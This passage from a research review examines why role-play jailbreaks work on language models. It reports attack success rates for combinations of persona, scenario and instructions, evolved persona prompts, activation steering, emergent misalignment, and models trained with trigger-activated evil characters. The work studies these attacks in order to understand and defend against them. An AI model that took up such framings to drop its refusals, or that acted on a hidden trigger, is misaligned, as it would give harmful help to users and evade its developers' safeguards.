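This comparison is flawed because, in every model but Gemma, the bare requests came with a system message telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, and the wrapped requests didn't. That message is itself a small persona prompt, so removing it could have contributed to the drop in refusals, but it's unlikely to be the main cause. Gemma had no system message in either condition, and its refusals still fell from 52.7% to 4.2% on AdvBench and from 41.0% to 5.9% on HarmBench. The test of individual parts kept the system message the same throughout, and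 the average refusal rate in three of the models still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%.

Gemma's starting refusal rates are probably too low. They come from a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. When language models judged a new set of answers to about half of the AdvBench requests, they labeled 98.8% of Gemma's answers to the bare requests as refusals.

### The eight combinations

Including or omitting each of the three parts gives eight versions of every prompt, one of which is the bare request. The judges marked each answer as a refusal, a harmful answer or something else, such as a safe discussion or an off-topic reply. These are the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over both test sets and all four wrappers:

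| Parts around the request | Refusals | Harmful answers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% | 10.5% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% | 15.4% |

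No part has much effect by itself. The persona alone raised the attack success rate by 3.7 percentage points, the scenario by 5.4 and the instructions by 12.5. Any two parts together raised it by at least 36 points.

With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the instructions raised the attack success rate by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4.

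That last figure slightly understates the persona's effect, because the other two parts had already raised the rate to about two-thirds, leaving less room for an increase. In the three-model averages, the persona added 31.2 points to the scenario alone and 24.5 to the instructions alone. It is fairer to average each part's contribution over the six possible orders of adding the parts, which gives 27.4 points for the instructions, 23.6 for the scenario and 15.3 for the persona. The persona still contributes the least, but it accounts for nearly a quarter of the total effect.

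Bayes' rule predicts a pattern like this, because the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. In the worked example with two personas, a passage that is 14 times more likely under the unrestricted character than under the other raises compliance from 3% to 13%. Two such passages together are 196 times more likely and raise it to 60%. But a model without personas would show the same pattern if it stopped refusing once enough cues favoured an answer.

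The table also shows that a model can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. The model refused about 24% of the time both with the persona and scenario and with the scenario and instructions, but the combination with instructions produced harmful answers 15 percentage points more often. Without instructions on what to write, the model more often gave an answer that was neither a refusal nor harmful.

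The size of these effects depends on the judges, who marked about 16% of the answers as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how far the results could move if every uncertain or "other" answer were counted in whichever way changed them most. The scenario's effect would stay positive, at 9.9 to 57.2 points, and so would the instructions' effect, at 17.9 to 66.1. The persona's effect could be anywhere from −26.5 to +46.3. Errors this one-sided are very unlikely, but the persona's effect is the least certain of the three.

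### Can a scenario imply a character?

Other parts of a wrapper besides the persona section also give clues about who is speaking. A request for a report on a security exercise suggests an author who takes part in such exercises, even if the prompt never names one. If the model infers the character from these clues, naming the character would add little, and deleting the persona section might leave the model playing much the same officer.

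This would explain why the persona added less when both of the other parts were present, but so could the limited room for an increase. It doesn't explain why the persona did so little alone, when nothing else in the prompt implied a character. Perhaps a military officer who receives a harmful request without context has no more reason to answer it than the Assistant does. The persona section also includes an assignment, so even the 3.7 points may not all come from the character.

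The persona, a named professional, sometimes made harmful answers less likely. In the military and red-team wrappers, adding it to the scenario and instructions lowered the attack success rate on AdvBench by about 7 points in Qwen2.5 and 9 points in Qwen3. With only the scenario and instructions around benign requests, the judges marked 32–43% of the answers as harmful, depending on the model. Adding the persona reduced this to 20–33%. Chowdhury and colleagues can't tell how much of this content was really harmful and how much the judges mislabeled. If much of it was harmful, the scenario and instructions led the models to produce material about attacks almost regardless of the request, and the persona reduced it.

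A smaller experiment on Llama varied only the scenario line across 32 requests, with the closing instructions unchanged and no persona. When the line asked for help carrying out an activity, Llama refused every request. When it asked for an analysis or assessment of the same activity, 53–81% of the answers were harmful, depending on the wording. The simpler of two explanations seems to be that the request looked more acceptable, which would mean the Assistant became more willing to answer while remaining the speaker. Alternatively, the word "analysis" may have implied an analyst.

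These results suggest that the named character is not the main cause of the reversal, at least when the character is a respectable professional. They don't show how much an implied character matters, or whether a villain would have had a larger effect than an officer. Replacing the officer with a villain, while keeping the scenario and instructions fixed, would test the second question.

### From the request to the start of the answer

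The researchers also checked whether the model still distinguished harmful requests from benign ones when it was about to comply. They computed the harmful–benign contrast by subtracting the average activations for the benign requests from the average for the harmful ones. They measured it at the words of the request and at the chat-template markers that introduce the reply, which are the last thing the model reads before it starts writing.

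Let r be the contrast for bare requests and δ the contrast for the same requests inside a wrapper. The score is

ρ = (δ·r) / (r·r)

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means nothing is left along that direction. Suppose r is (3, 4). If the wrapped contrast at the request is (3, 3), the score there is (9 + 12) / 25 = 0.84. If the wrapped contrast at the start of the answer is (1, 0), the score there is 3 / 25 = 0.12. In the second case, the contrast is shorter and has also turned away from its original direction.

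The real results are similar. On AdvBench, in the later layers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, requests that the models no longer refused scored 0.75–0.80 at the request but only 0.09–0.14 at the start of the answer. When the models still refused, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26–0.30. (Qwen3 never refused a wrapped request, so it has no comparison group.) HarmBench showed the same pattern with somewhat higher scores. The contrast stays strong at the request but weakens where the answer begins, which Chowdhury and colleagues call safety-relay attenuation. This agrees with other evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

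Part of this result follows from how the models are built. They process text from left to right, so nothing after the request can affect the activations at the request. Only the text before the request could have weakened the contrast there, though the closing instructions may still have affected the answer.

The low score at the start of the answer may also partly reflect the fact that the model is about to comply. Just before a model writes, its activations have to reflect what it is about to write. If it is about to produce the same kind of report for the harmful request and the benign one, the contrast between the two sets of activations should be small, whatever caused the model to comply.

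Even requests that kept their refusal scored no more than about 0.4 at the start of the answer on either test set, so a wrapper greatly weakens the contrast whether or not it succeeds. Some of these groups were tiny, such as the 4 of 457 Llama requests on AdvBench that kept their refusal under the academic wrapper. But the gap between kept and lost refusals remained when the researchers left out the small groups and measured every request against a common reference. The missing system message also affects these scores, except in Gemma, which showed the same pattern.

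### Restoring refusal and its cost

To test whether the weakened contrast matters, the researchers added the lost part back at the start of the answer, without changing the prompt. With the best settings, Llama again refused every harmful request it had stopped refusing under each of the four wrappers. The edit raised Qwen3's refusals by 99.2 points under the red-team wrapper but by only 0.2 under the military one. The researchers built and tested these edits on the same requests, so the results show that activations at this point can control refusal but not how reliably an edit would work on new requests.

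They tested the individual parts more strictly. For each part, they subtracted the average activations with the part from the average without it, and used the difference to steer the model back towards its state without that part. They then measured the effect on 258 AdvBench requests that they had not used to build the directions. The changes in attack success rate, in percentage points, were:

| Part the edit reversed | Llama | Gemma | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
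|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario (no persona in the prompt) | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Instructions (no persona in the prompt) | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Persona (all three parts in the prompt) | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

The last row is only weak evidence against the representation account. The difference between average activations with and without a persona is a kind of persona direction, and reversing it did very little outside Gemma. But in these tests, the persona text had raised the attack success rate by only about 5 points in Llama and had lowered it in both Qwen models, so the edit had little to undo. Also, if the scenario already implied a character, subtracting the two averages would have cancelled out most of that character.

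The edits also made models refuse harmless requests. Reversing the scenario raised refusals of these requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, which then refused 89% of them. The increase was about 14 points in Qwen2.5 and almost zero in Qwen3. In Gemma, at least, the direction seems to control refusal in general, so the edit didn't restore the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

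A narrower edit in Llama was more selective. Attention consists of many small units called heads. The researchers copied the outputs of three heads from a run without the scenario into a run of the same request with it. The attack success rate fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of benign requests rose by only 0.4 points. But under this wrapper only 14% of the answers to benign requests were useful before the edit, so it's hard to know what the edit would do to a model that was working well. When the researchers tested what the three heads respond to, they found that the heads affected whether Llama treated a request as something to carry out or something to analyse, but that this effect also changed between different wordings of the same instruction.

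### Instructions that compete with safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an older explanation, competing objectives, which mentions neither characters nor internal states. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm. A jailbreak can exploit conflicts between these objectives by making a refusal go against the training to predict text or follow instructions.

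Their evidence comes from simple attacks that don't give the model a character to play, tested on 32 harmful requests. One attack told GPT-4 to begin its answer with a particular cheerful sentence, after which a refusal would be unlikely. It worked on 22% of the requests. When the opening was a plain greeting instead, it worked on 6%, close to the 3% for the bare requests. Another attack gave the model rules against using common refusal phrases. It worked on 25% of the requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules.

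Wei and colleagues explain DAN in the same way. The prompt contains many instructions for playing the character and specifies the label that the answer must begin with. On this view, the character is mainly a reason to give these instructions. Their results for another prompt, which cast GPT-4 as an evil confidant, fit this view quite well. That prompt worked on none of the requests when placed in the user's message but on 53% when placed in the system prompt, even though the character was the same. The most successful role-play prompt in the study, which also combined a character with detailed instructions, worked on 75%.

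This explanation is compatible with the broad version of the context account, because the attacker still works only through text. It differs from persona selection because the text changes which reply the model's training favours, without necessarily changing the model's persona.

Several results from Chowdhury and colleagues fit this explanation. The closing instructions, which contain rules and a set opening like the attacks on GPT-4, had the largest average effect, and the named character had the smallest. The high rate of harmful answers to benign requests also makes sense if the model was following instructions to describe attacks.

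But the closing instructions alone raised the attack success rate by only 12.5 points, less than we would expect if pressure to follow instructions were the main reason the prompt worked. A supporter of this explanation could reply that the scenario also competes with safety, by making the answer look helpful. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses the term in this wider sense and includes claims that a request is for research or education. However, almost any successful prompt gives the model some reason to answer, so in this sense the explanation rules out very little. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes it as a prominent hypothesis and the causes of these failures as insufficiently understood.

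Wei and colleagues proposed another cause of jailbreaks, called mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers fewer kinds of text than pre-training does, so a model may be able to handle an unusual prompt without having learned to refuse in that setting. Their main example was a request in an encoded form that GPT-4 could read. A military briefing is much less unusual, but it could still be rare in safety training. If this is why role-play works, training the model to refuse in many different scenarios should fix much of the problem without changing how firmly it holds its Assistant persona.

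Splitting up the closing instructions could test the competing-objectives explanation more sharply. Chowdhury and colleagues treated the task, the rules and the opening of the answer as one part. If the rules and the opening account for most of that part's effect, that would favour competing objectives. If the task matters more, the effect may depend on what kind of document the model infers it is writing, which is closer to an implied character.

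### Persona prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm

*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing personas alone. The researchers began with descriptions of 35 characters from novels and films and removed the names and backgrounds, leaving only personality traits. A language model then repeatedly blended and rewrote the descriptions. After each round, the researchers kept the 35 that produced the fewest refusals. The resulting prompts did not refer to any particular harmful request.

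After 40 rounds, the best prompts had almost eliminated refusals. On AdvBench, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 98.7% to 1.3%, and GPT-4o's from 99.2% to 0.8%. Zhang and colleagues summarise the effect across several models as a 50–70% reduction, which is closer to their results when they used a prompt on a model it hadn't evolved on. On a collection of existing jailbreak prompts, for example, the prompt evolved on GPT-4o-mini cut refusals from 88% to 37% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 93% to 75% in Llama-3.1-8B.

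Harmful answers hardly increased. On AdvBench, the attack success rate rose from 4.8% to 5.0% in GPT-4o-mini and from 3.7% to 4.4% in GPT-4o. The models changed the subject in a friendly way and offered something harmless instead of refusing, so counting only refusals would have made this look like an almost perfect jailbreak.

As the prompts evolved, they also had less to do with character. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, only 1 of the 35 original descriptions included a request for short sentences, but 29 of the final ones did. Requests for self-deprecating humour rose from 3 to 23, and in the GPT-4o experiment from 3 to 30. The search had mostly found a style in which the usual formal refusal would sound wrong. This fits the competing-objectives explanation well, since Wei and colleagues had already found that restricting a model to short words could make its standard refusals less likely.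 In the newer experiment, however, the model stopped using the wording of a refusal but still withheld the harmful content.

The persona prompts made other attacks stronger. The clearest case is an attack that rewrites the harmful request persuasively, often with an invented justification. Adding the evolved persona raised its success rate on AdvBench from 48.1% to 68.1% in GPT-4o-mini and from 54.6% to 71.2% in GPT-4o. Similar gains for attacks written in transliterated Arabic are less trustworthy, because the researchers counted an attack as successful whenever GPT-4o refused to translate the answer back into English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona weakens refusal, making the model more susceptible to the rest of the prompt. Similarly, in the role-play wrappers, the persona had little effect alone but a much larger one when the prompt also contained a scenario or instructions.

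The character mattered more when the researchers selected prompts for harmful answers instead of for few refusals. The winning persona was a charming manipulator with a thirst for power. With this persona, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to the existing jailbreak prompts 45.1% of the time, compared with 28.8% with the cheerful persona and 22.5% with no persona. So a villain may draw out harmful content that a playful character doesn't. But the judge was looking for offensiveness as well as danger, so a menacing tone could have made a harmless answer count as harmful. The persona also didn't help the persuasive attack, which succeeded 43.7% of the time with it and 44.1% without it.

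### The record of current commercial models

The experiments that separate the parts of a role-play prompt used small open models, and the evolved personas targeted old commercial models. Larger models seem less vulnerable. Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers to 34.2% of AdvBench requests in the red-team wrapper, while the related 8B model did so for about 82% of a subset of those requests. Letting a model reason before it answers helped much less. Qwen3 with reasoning turned on still gave harmful answers to 91.1% of wrapped requests on AdvBench and 87.9% on HarmBench.

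The main published figures for current commercial models don't cover role-play separately. OpenAI's 2026 account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A safety overview from OpenAI also describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks, including in longer interactions. When Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported a low overall level of misaligned behaviour, but that measure covers both cooperation with a user's misuse and different problems, such as deception by the model.

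Independent testing comes closer to an answer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* covers 7,826 harmful goals and counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agree. But its fixed templates and its persuasive reframing both group role-play with other methods, so we can't tell from its success rates how much role-play contributed or which part of a role-play prompt still has an effect.

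Better resistance could come from several sources. OpenAI combines trained refusals with separate classifiers, some of which read the model's activations for signs of cyber abuse. A role-play prompt could shift the model's character and still fail because of a classifier. Companies may also train a model to refuse the role-play format itself. In 2023, three of the four role-play prompts that Wei and colleagues took from a jailbreak-sharing site failed on every harmful request to Claude v1.3, and the fourth worked on only 9%. But Claude also refused a harmless request placed inside them. Unless testers also include harmless role-play requests, they can't tell from a low attack success rate whether a model stays in its Assistant persona or has learned to turn down role-play.

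## Do models represent personas internally, and do jailbreaks activate them?

Language models have internal directions for traits such as malice and flattery, and strengthening one makes a model show that trait. In GPT-4o, prompts that introduce an unrestricted character strongly activate a feature of this kind. There is much less evidence that this activation makes the prompts work.

### Extracting a persona direction

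Most research on persona directions uses the method from *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). It needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps and applies them to evil and three other traits.

The researchers write two opposite instructions, such as to act with malice and to be harmless, and ask the model the same questions under each. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, for 100 answers per persona. A separate judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only the answers that pass on both. Without this filter, a refusal under the evil instruction would count as an example of evil.

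For each remaining answer, they average the activations at one layer over all the tokens the model wrote. As in the pirate example, the persona direction is the average for answers that show the trait minus the average for answers that show its opposite. Both sets answer the same questions, so the topics largely cancel out. But the activations are recorded while the model is writing in character, so a high score along the direction could be a cause of the evil writing or only a result of it.

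The researchers use steering to test whether the direction can cause the trait. They add the direction while the model answers different, neutral questions with no persona instruction, and check whether the judge's scores for evil rise. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that expression of a trait rose steadily with the strength of the added direction, and that subtracting the direction suppressed the trait. Directions for opposite traits were also strongly opposed, as they should be if they represent something like a personality.

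A direction can still affect much more than the trait it is named after. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that showed a trait. They added the trait's direction to the activations during training and removed it afterwards. This is meant to reduce how much of the trait the model learns, because the added direction already supplies it.

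Adding the direction during training did little to prevent hallucination (confidently making things up). Even at the strongest setting, all three models still scored at least 70% for the trait. But compared with the same training without the direction, it lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B. The hallucination data had apparently weakened the models' refusals, and adding the direction prevented much of that damage.

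This result appears to show the link between persona directions and refusal that the representation account depends on. Alternatively, the "hallucination" direction may include a general tendency to comply, which entered the averages along with the invented facts. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

### Can prompts and training move the same direction?

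In experiments by Chen and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues cite, system prompts, examples and fine-tuning data all moved the model along the same persona directions. The result for system prompts isn't very surprising, because the method finds the directions by comparing instructions. The results for examples and fine-tuning are more informative. Examples can show a trait without naming it, and they still move the model along the direction that researchers found using instructions.

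Many experiments on harmful personas change the model's weights, while a role-play jailbreak changes only its input. If both act through the same direction in the model's activations, experiments on fine-tuned models are also evidence about prompted ones. However, fine-tuning could also change many things that a prompt does not.

The directions also seem to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved at different points in pre-training. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex in the third person and had the model continue the text. They could extract directions that worked after only 0.22% of pre-training, and these also steered the finished assistant.

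The early directions differed from those at the end of pre-training, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The traits also developed at different speeds. The evil direction reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one was still weak at the end of pre-training.

The post-training stage that teaches a model to prefer some answers to others reduced evil and sycophantic behaviour the most. Adding the evil direction still made the finished assistant more evil, so post-training had suppressed the trait without removing the model's ability to express it. A role-play prompt could therefore draw on a persona the model already has.

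Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence may be one-sided. Representations inherited from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than those that form later. If so, researchers would find the inherited ones more often and overestimate how much of the Assistant's behaviour they explain.

### The toxic persona feature

Researchers have to choose a trait before they can extract a persona direction for it. They don't have to do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. For example, the activations for a line of pirate dialogue might be roughly 5 times a "sailing" direction plus 2 times a "threat" direction, with 0 for almost every other direction on the list.

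The network learns the list of directions without any labels. Each direction is called a feature, and people name it after looking at the texts in which it scores highest. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o, of which 64 are active for any one token.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used these features to study why training on insecure code makes a model malicious in general, which Betley and colleagues had called emergent misalignment. They found that training on bad advice in eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, had the same effect. When someone who needed money quickly asked for help, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank.

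They compared the average activation of every feature before and after training, using 44 questions that might draw out malicious answers. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most and kept the 10 that best controlled the misalignment.

The strongest feature, labeled "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary documents on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as wartime airmen joking about their attacks. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activation also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

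Wang and colleagues also found a reason why training on bad advice would strengthen this feature. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it better at predicting the bad advice in the training data. Adopting the persona is thus a quick way to reduce the model's errors during training, but it also brings other villainous behaviour. Some reasoning models rewarded for bad advice mentioned another character, such as DAN, in their written reasoning.

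The toxic persona produces only some kinds of bad behaviour. It increased recommendations of illegal acts but didn't make answers less accurate. A feature for sarcasm did reduce accuracy. Several of the ten features involved sarcasm or fiction, and no single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviour in any fine-tuned model.

The feature can also become more active without bad behaviour. Its activation increased substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Finding the feature active during a jailbreak is therefore not enough to show that it affected the answer.

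### Replication in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant.

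Gemma 3 27B has a feature that responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. Steering with this feature alone produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for the most harmful fine-tuning. The steered model's answers described it as a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, sometimes with a disclaimer that the plans were hypothetical.

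Almost any strong push on the activations might make a model behave badly, so Vetter and colleagues ran a control. They steered each model in the control with 50 features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. In the three smaller models, the highest misalignment rates averaged 0.2% or less for random features and 2.2–4.6% for features the researchers had chosen for their meaning. So the meaning of a feature matters, although only about a fifth of the chosen features caused any misalignment.

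Two of their other results bear directly on jailbreaks. How much fine-tuning had strengthened a feature didn't predict how much misalignment the feature could cause. And in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, weakening the feature that could cause the most misalignment didn't remove the misalignment from the fine-tuned models across all the training domains. Strengthening a feature can therefore produce a behaviour even if that feature isn't why a particular model shows it.

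### Does emergent misalignment involve an evil persona?

If fine-tuning had given these models a consistent evil character, they should also describe themselves as evil. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this in Qwen2.5-32B by asking the model whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one.

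Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet these three models gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 65–97% of the test questions. In all six models, the direction for harmful behaviour was almost at right angles to the direction for self-assessment.

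Some villains lie about themselves or think they are good, so the persona explanation could still be right. But either answer would then fit the explanation, which makes it harder to test. It may be simpler to say that training changed some of a character's traits and left others alone.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue more directly against an evil persona. They found that a fine-tuned model became more evil on questions that the original model represented similarly to the training data. The average correlation between evil and distance from the training data was −0.73. Models prompted to be evil showed no such trend. Fine-tuning therefore seems to spread evil behaviour outwards from the training data, rather than making the model evil on all questions as a prompt does.

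This comparison may exaggerate the difference. For their main set of questions, Li and colleagues kept only those to which a small model with an evil prompt gave evil answers. Other models with an evil prompt might also give evil answers to these questions almost every time, leaving little variation for distance to explain.

The evidence about directions is harder to dismiss. In one Olmo model, the misalignment direction from medical training was similar to the one from financial training (a cosine similarity of 0.77) but unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Ablating the insecure-code direction made the model trained on medical advice more misaligned. If there is a shared evil persona, the insecure-code direction doesn't represent it.

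Fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to play characters in general. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer moral questionnaires as 100 different people. Before fine-tuning, 19% of GPT-4o's answers were at the ends of the scale. This rose to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, but also to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. Both kinds of fine-tuning also made repeated answers from the same character less consistent, though insecure code had the larger effect.

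Some of the misalignment may just come from training on unusual data. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but unpopular tastes, and 5.9% of its coherent answers to the usual test questions counted as misaligned. When they rescored one set of existing answers with different judges and cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, so small differences between studies mean little.

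These objections weaken the idea that narrow training switches a model to a single evil persona. They are less of a problem for the steering results, which show that some character-like features can cause malicious behaviour whatever happens in fine-tuning. The steering results matter more for role-play jailbreaks, because a prompt doesn't change the weights and so can't cause the kind of lasting damage that Costa and Vicente describe.

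### Models trained to have an evil character

Su, Zhou and colleagues connect fine-tuning with jailbreaks in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They distinguish character, a lasting disposition that a model learns in training, from persona, the way that disposition shows in a given context. On this view, a model can have an evil character and still behave well in most conversations because nothing in them brings out the matching persona.

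Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to have an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character. GPT-5 wrote the training answers in character, 6,000 for each trait in each of three areas (health, careers and car maintenance). The questions were ordinary. In one, a user asks about an ankle that hurts after cold showers, and the evil answer recommends letting it get worse.

The evil training made both models clearly more malicious and hardly affected their scores on a general knowledge test. Training on merely incorrect advice had almost no effect on malice but lowered the knowledge scores. Su and colleagues conclude that learning a character matters more than learning errors. But the evil answers were openly malicious, so the spread of malice from health questions to careers is less surprising than its spread from insecure code to unrelated topics. The contrast also doesn't hold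 for all models, since the same kind of incorrect advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Next, they trained models to show the character only after a trigger, which was a short phrase or rare word at the start of the user's message. For each trait, the training set had 500 examples with the trigger and an answer in character, and 500 with the same kind of question but without the trigger and with an ordinary answer. The answers never mentioned the trigger.

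After training, the trigger sharply increased the trained trait while the other traits stayed low. Without the trigger, the models showed about as much of each trait as before training. One of the triggers named the evil persona outright, so the model could have relied on associations it had already learned for the word "evil". A rare word has no such associations, so it shows more clearly that arbitrary text can activate a learned persona.

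Finally, they tested what they call persona-aligned jailbreaks on 100 harmful instructions. These prompts encourage the attitude of the trained character, such as contempt for moral rules, without using the usual vocabulary of role-play. The judge counted an answer as a success only if it contained usable harmful content. The attack success rates were:

| Character | Llama, before training | Llama, after training | Qwen, before training | Qwen, after training |
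|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 1% | 76% | 0% | 81% |
| Sycophantic | 0% | 56% | 0% | 45% |
| Hallucinating | 0% | 72% | 0% | 81% |

In the models with a trigger, the same kind of prompt succeeded 44–95% of the time when the trigger was present. Without it, the models still refused 92–97% of harmful requests.

The results for the hallucinating character are a problem for the explanation. A character that makes things up has no obvious reason to help with harm, yet it was as vulnerable as the evil one in Qwen and nearly as vulnerable in Llama. The training may have weakened refusal in general, since Tang and colleagues trained models on different hallucination data and those models gave harmful answers to 61–91% of HarmBench requests without any persona prompt. Su and colleagues don't report how often direct requests succeeded on the models without a trigger, so it's unclear how much the persona-aligned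 prompts added.

The prompts for the sycophantic and hallucinating characters also contained rules against disagreeing or expressing doubt. As Wei and colleagues' competing-objectives explanation predicts, such rules make refusal harder, whether or not they activate a character. The untrained models resisted them almost completely, so the rules can't have been enough alone, but they could have had a larger effect after training weakened refusal.

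### What the evil direction shows about a jailbreak

Su and colleagues used Chen and colleagues' method to extract an evil direction and measured it in Qwen2.5-14B. Training examples that pushed the model further along the direction led to more evil behaviour. In the model with a trigger, answers that scored higher along the direction were also more evil. In both kinds of model, successful persona-aligned jailbreaks scored far higher along it than refused direct requests.

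The last comparison comes closest to testing the representation account, but it can't separate several possible causes. A persona direction could rise because the prompt contains a villain, because the reply contains harmful text or because a persona is causing the model to comply. These possibilities predict different patterns if researchers compare four groups:

| Prompt and result | Direction reflects a villain in the prompt | Direction reflects harm in the reply | Persona causes compliance |
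|---|---|---|---|
| Persona jailbreak, succeeds | High | High | High |
| Persona jailbreak, fails | High | Low | Lower |
| Other jailbreak, succeeds | Low | High | Low |
| Direct request, fails | Low | Low | Low |

Su and colleagues compared the first group with the last, but all three possibilities predict the same result for those two. They also averaged the activations over the model's replies, which contained malicious instructions in one set and refusals in the other, so we would expect a direction built from evil answers to score higher on the first set. They describe this evidence as correlational.

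The prompts also almost never worked until the models had learned an evil character, and most models targeted by role-play jailbreaks haven't learned one. Taken at face value, this suggests that a persona-aligned prompt needs an existing character to activate, and that the villains every model learns about in pre-training weren't enough. If so, ordinary role-play jailbreaks must either activate those villains more strongly or work in some other way.

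Wang and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks activate the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o without any harmful fine-tuning. They took 15,000 prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection of jailbreaks and 15,000 harmless instructions, had a model pick out those that described a transgressive persona in detail, and measured the feature's peak activation. A random persona jailbreak activated the feature more strongly than a random harmless instruction 96% of the time, and more strongly than a random jailbreak without such a persona 93% of the time.

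This answers the objection about evil training, because ordinary GPT-4o had no such training. It also rules out harmful replies as the cause, because the researchers measured only the prompts. But they didn't record which prompts worked, so the toxic persona feature may just respond to a villain in the text. The feature was also highly active on offensive passages that users had pasted into a chat, where the model wasn't necessarily playing a character. Gupta and colleagues describe a similar risk for deception classifiers, which may respond to villainous characters or role-play framing when nobody is being deceptive.

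The 93% figure may also partly reflect the choice of comparison group. Shen and colleagues classed fewer than a tenth of their prompts as jailbreaks, so by their count most of the prompts in that group weren't jailbreaks, which would make the persona jailbreaks easier to tell apart. A better comparison would use only jailbreaks that work and check whether those without a persona also activate the feature.

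The test also doesn't cover every kind of role-play. Chowdhury and colleagues' prompts used analysts and military officers, who aren't transgressive characters, and still removed nearly all refusals. If the toxic persona feature stays low for those prompts, it can't explain why they work. Some other persona might, but researchers would have to identify it before looking at the results, because otherwise they could always find a feature that fits.

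Even if persona activation perfectly matched jailbreak success, it might not be the cause. Ablating the persona direction during a role-play jailbreak tests this more directly, and *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports such a test in a model that isn't a standard transformer. Ablating the persona direction alone left the attack success rate at 79.5%, and the model still didn't refuse. Strengthening refusal alone lowered the rate to 38.0%, and doing both lowered it to 17.5%.

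In that model, the persona direction seems to have helped the jailbreak, but removing it wasn't enough to restore refusal. The researchers defined the direction as whatever the role-play text added to a harmful prompt, so it probably included the scenario and the answering instructions as well as the character. Repeating the test with a direction from Chen and colleagues' method would show how much the character contributes. The test would also need to cover ordinary transformers. In those models, the role-play direction pointed partly the same way as the refusal direction, so ablating it could also remove some of the refusal.

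## How firmly is a model held in its Assistant persona?

A role-play prompt can easily move a model away from its Assistant persona, but ordinary requests can bring it back. *The Assistant Axis* measured these movements along a single internal direction, then pushed models back along it during real role-play jailbreaks. This prevented many of the harmful answers even though the prompts were the same, which is some of the best evidence for the representation account. The evidence on how long a persona lasts is more mixed, because the persona seems to depend on text that keeps renewing it.

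### A map of 275 roles

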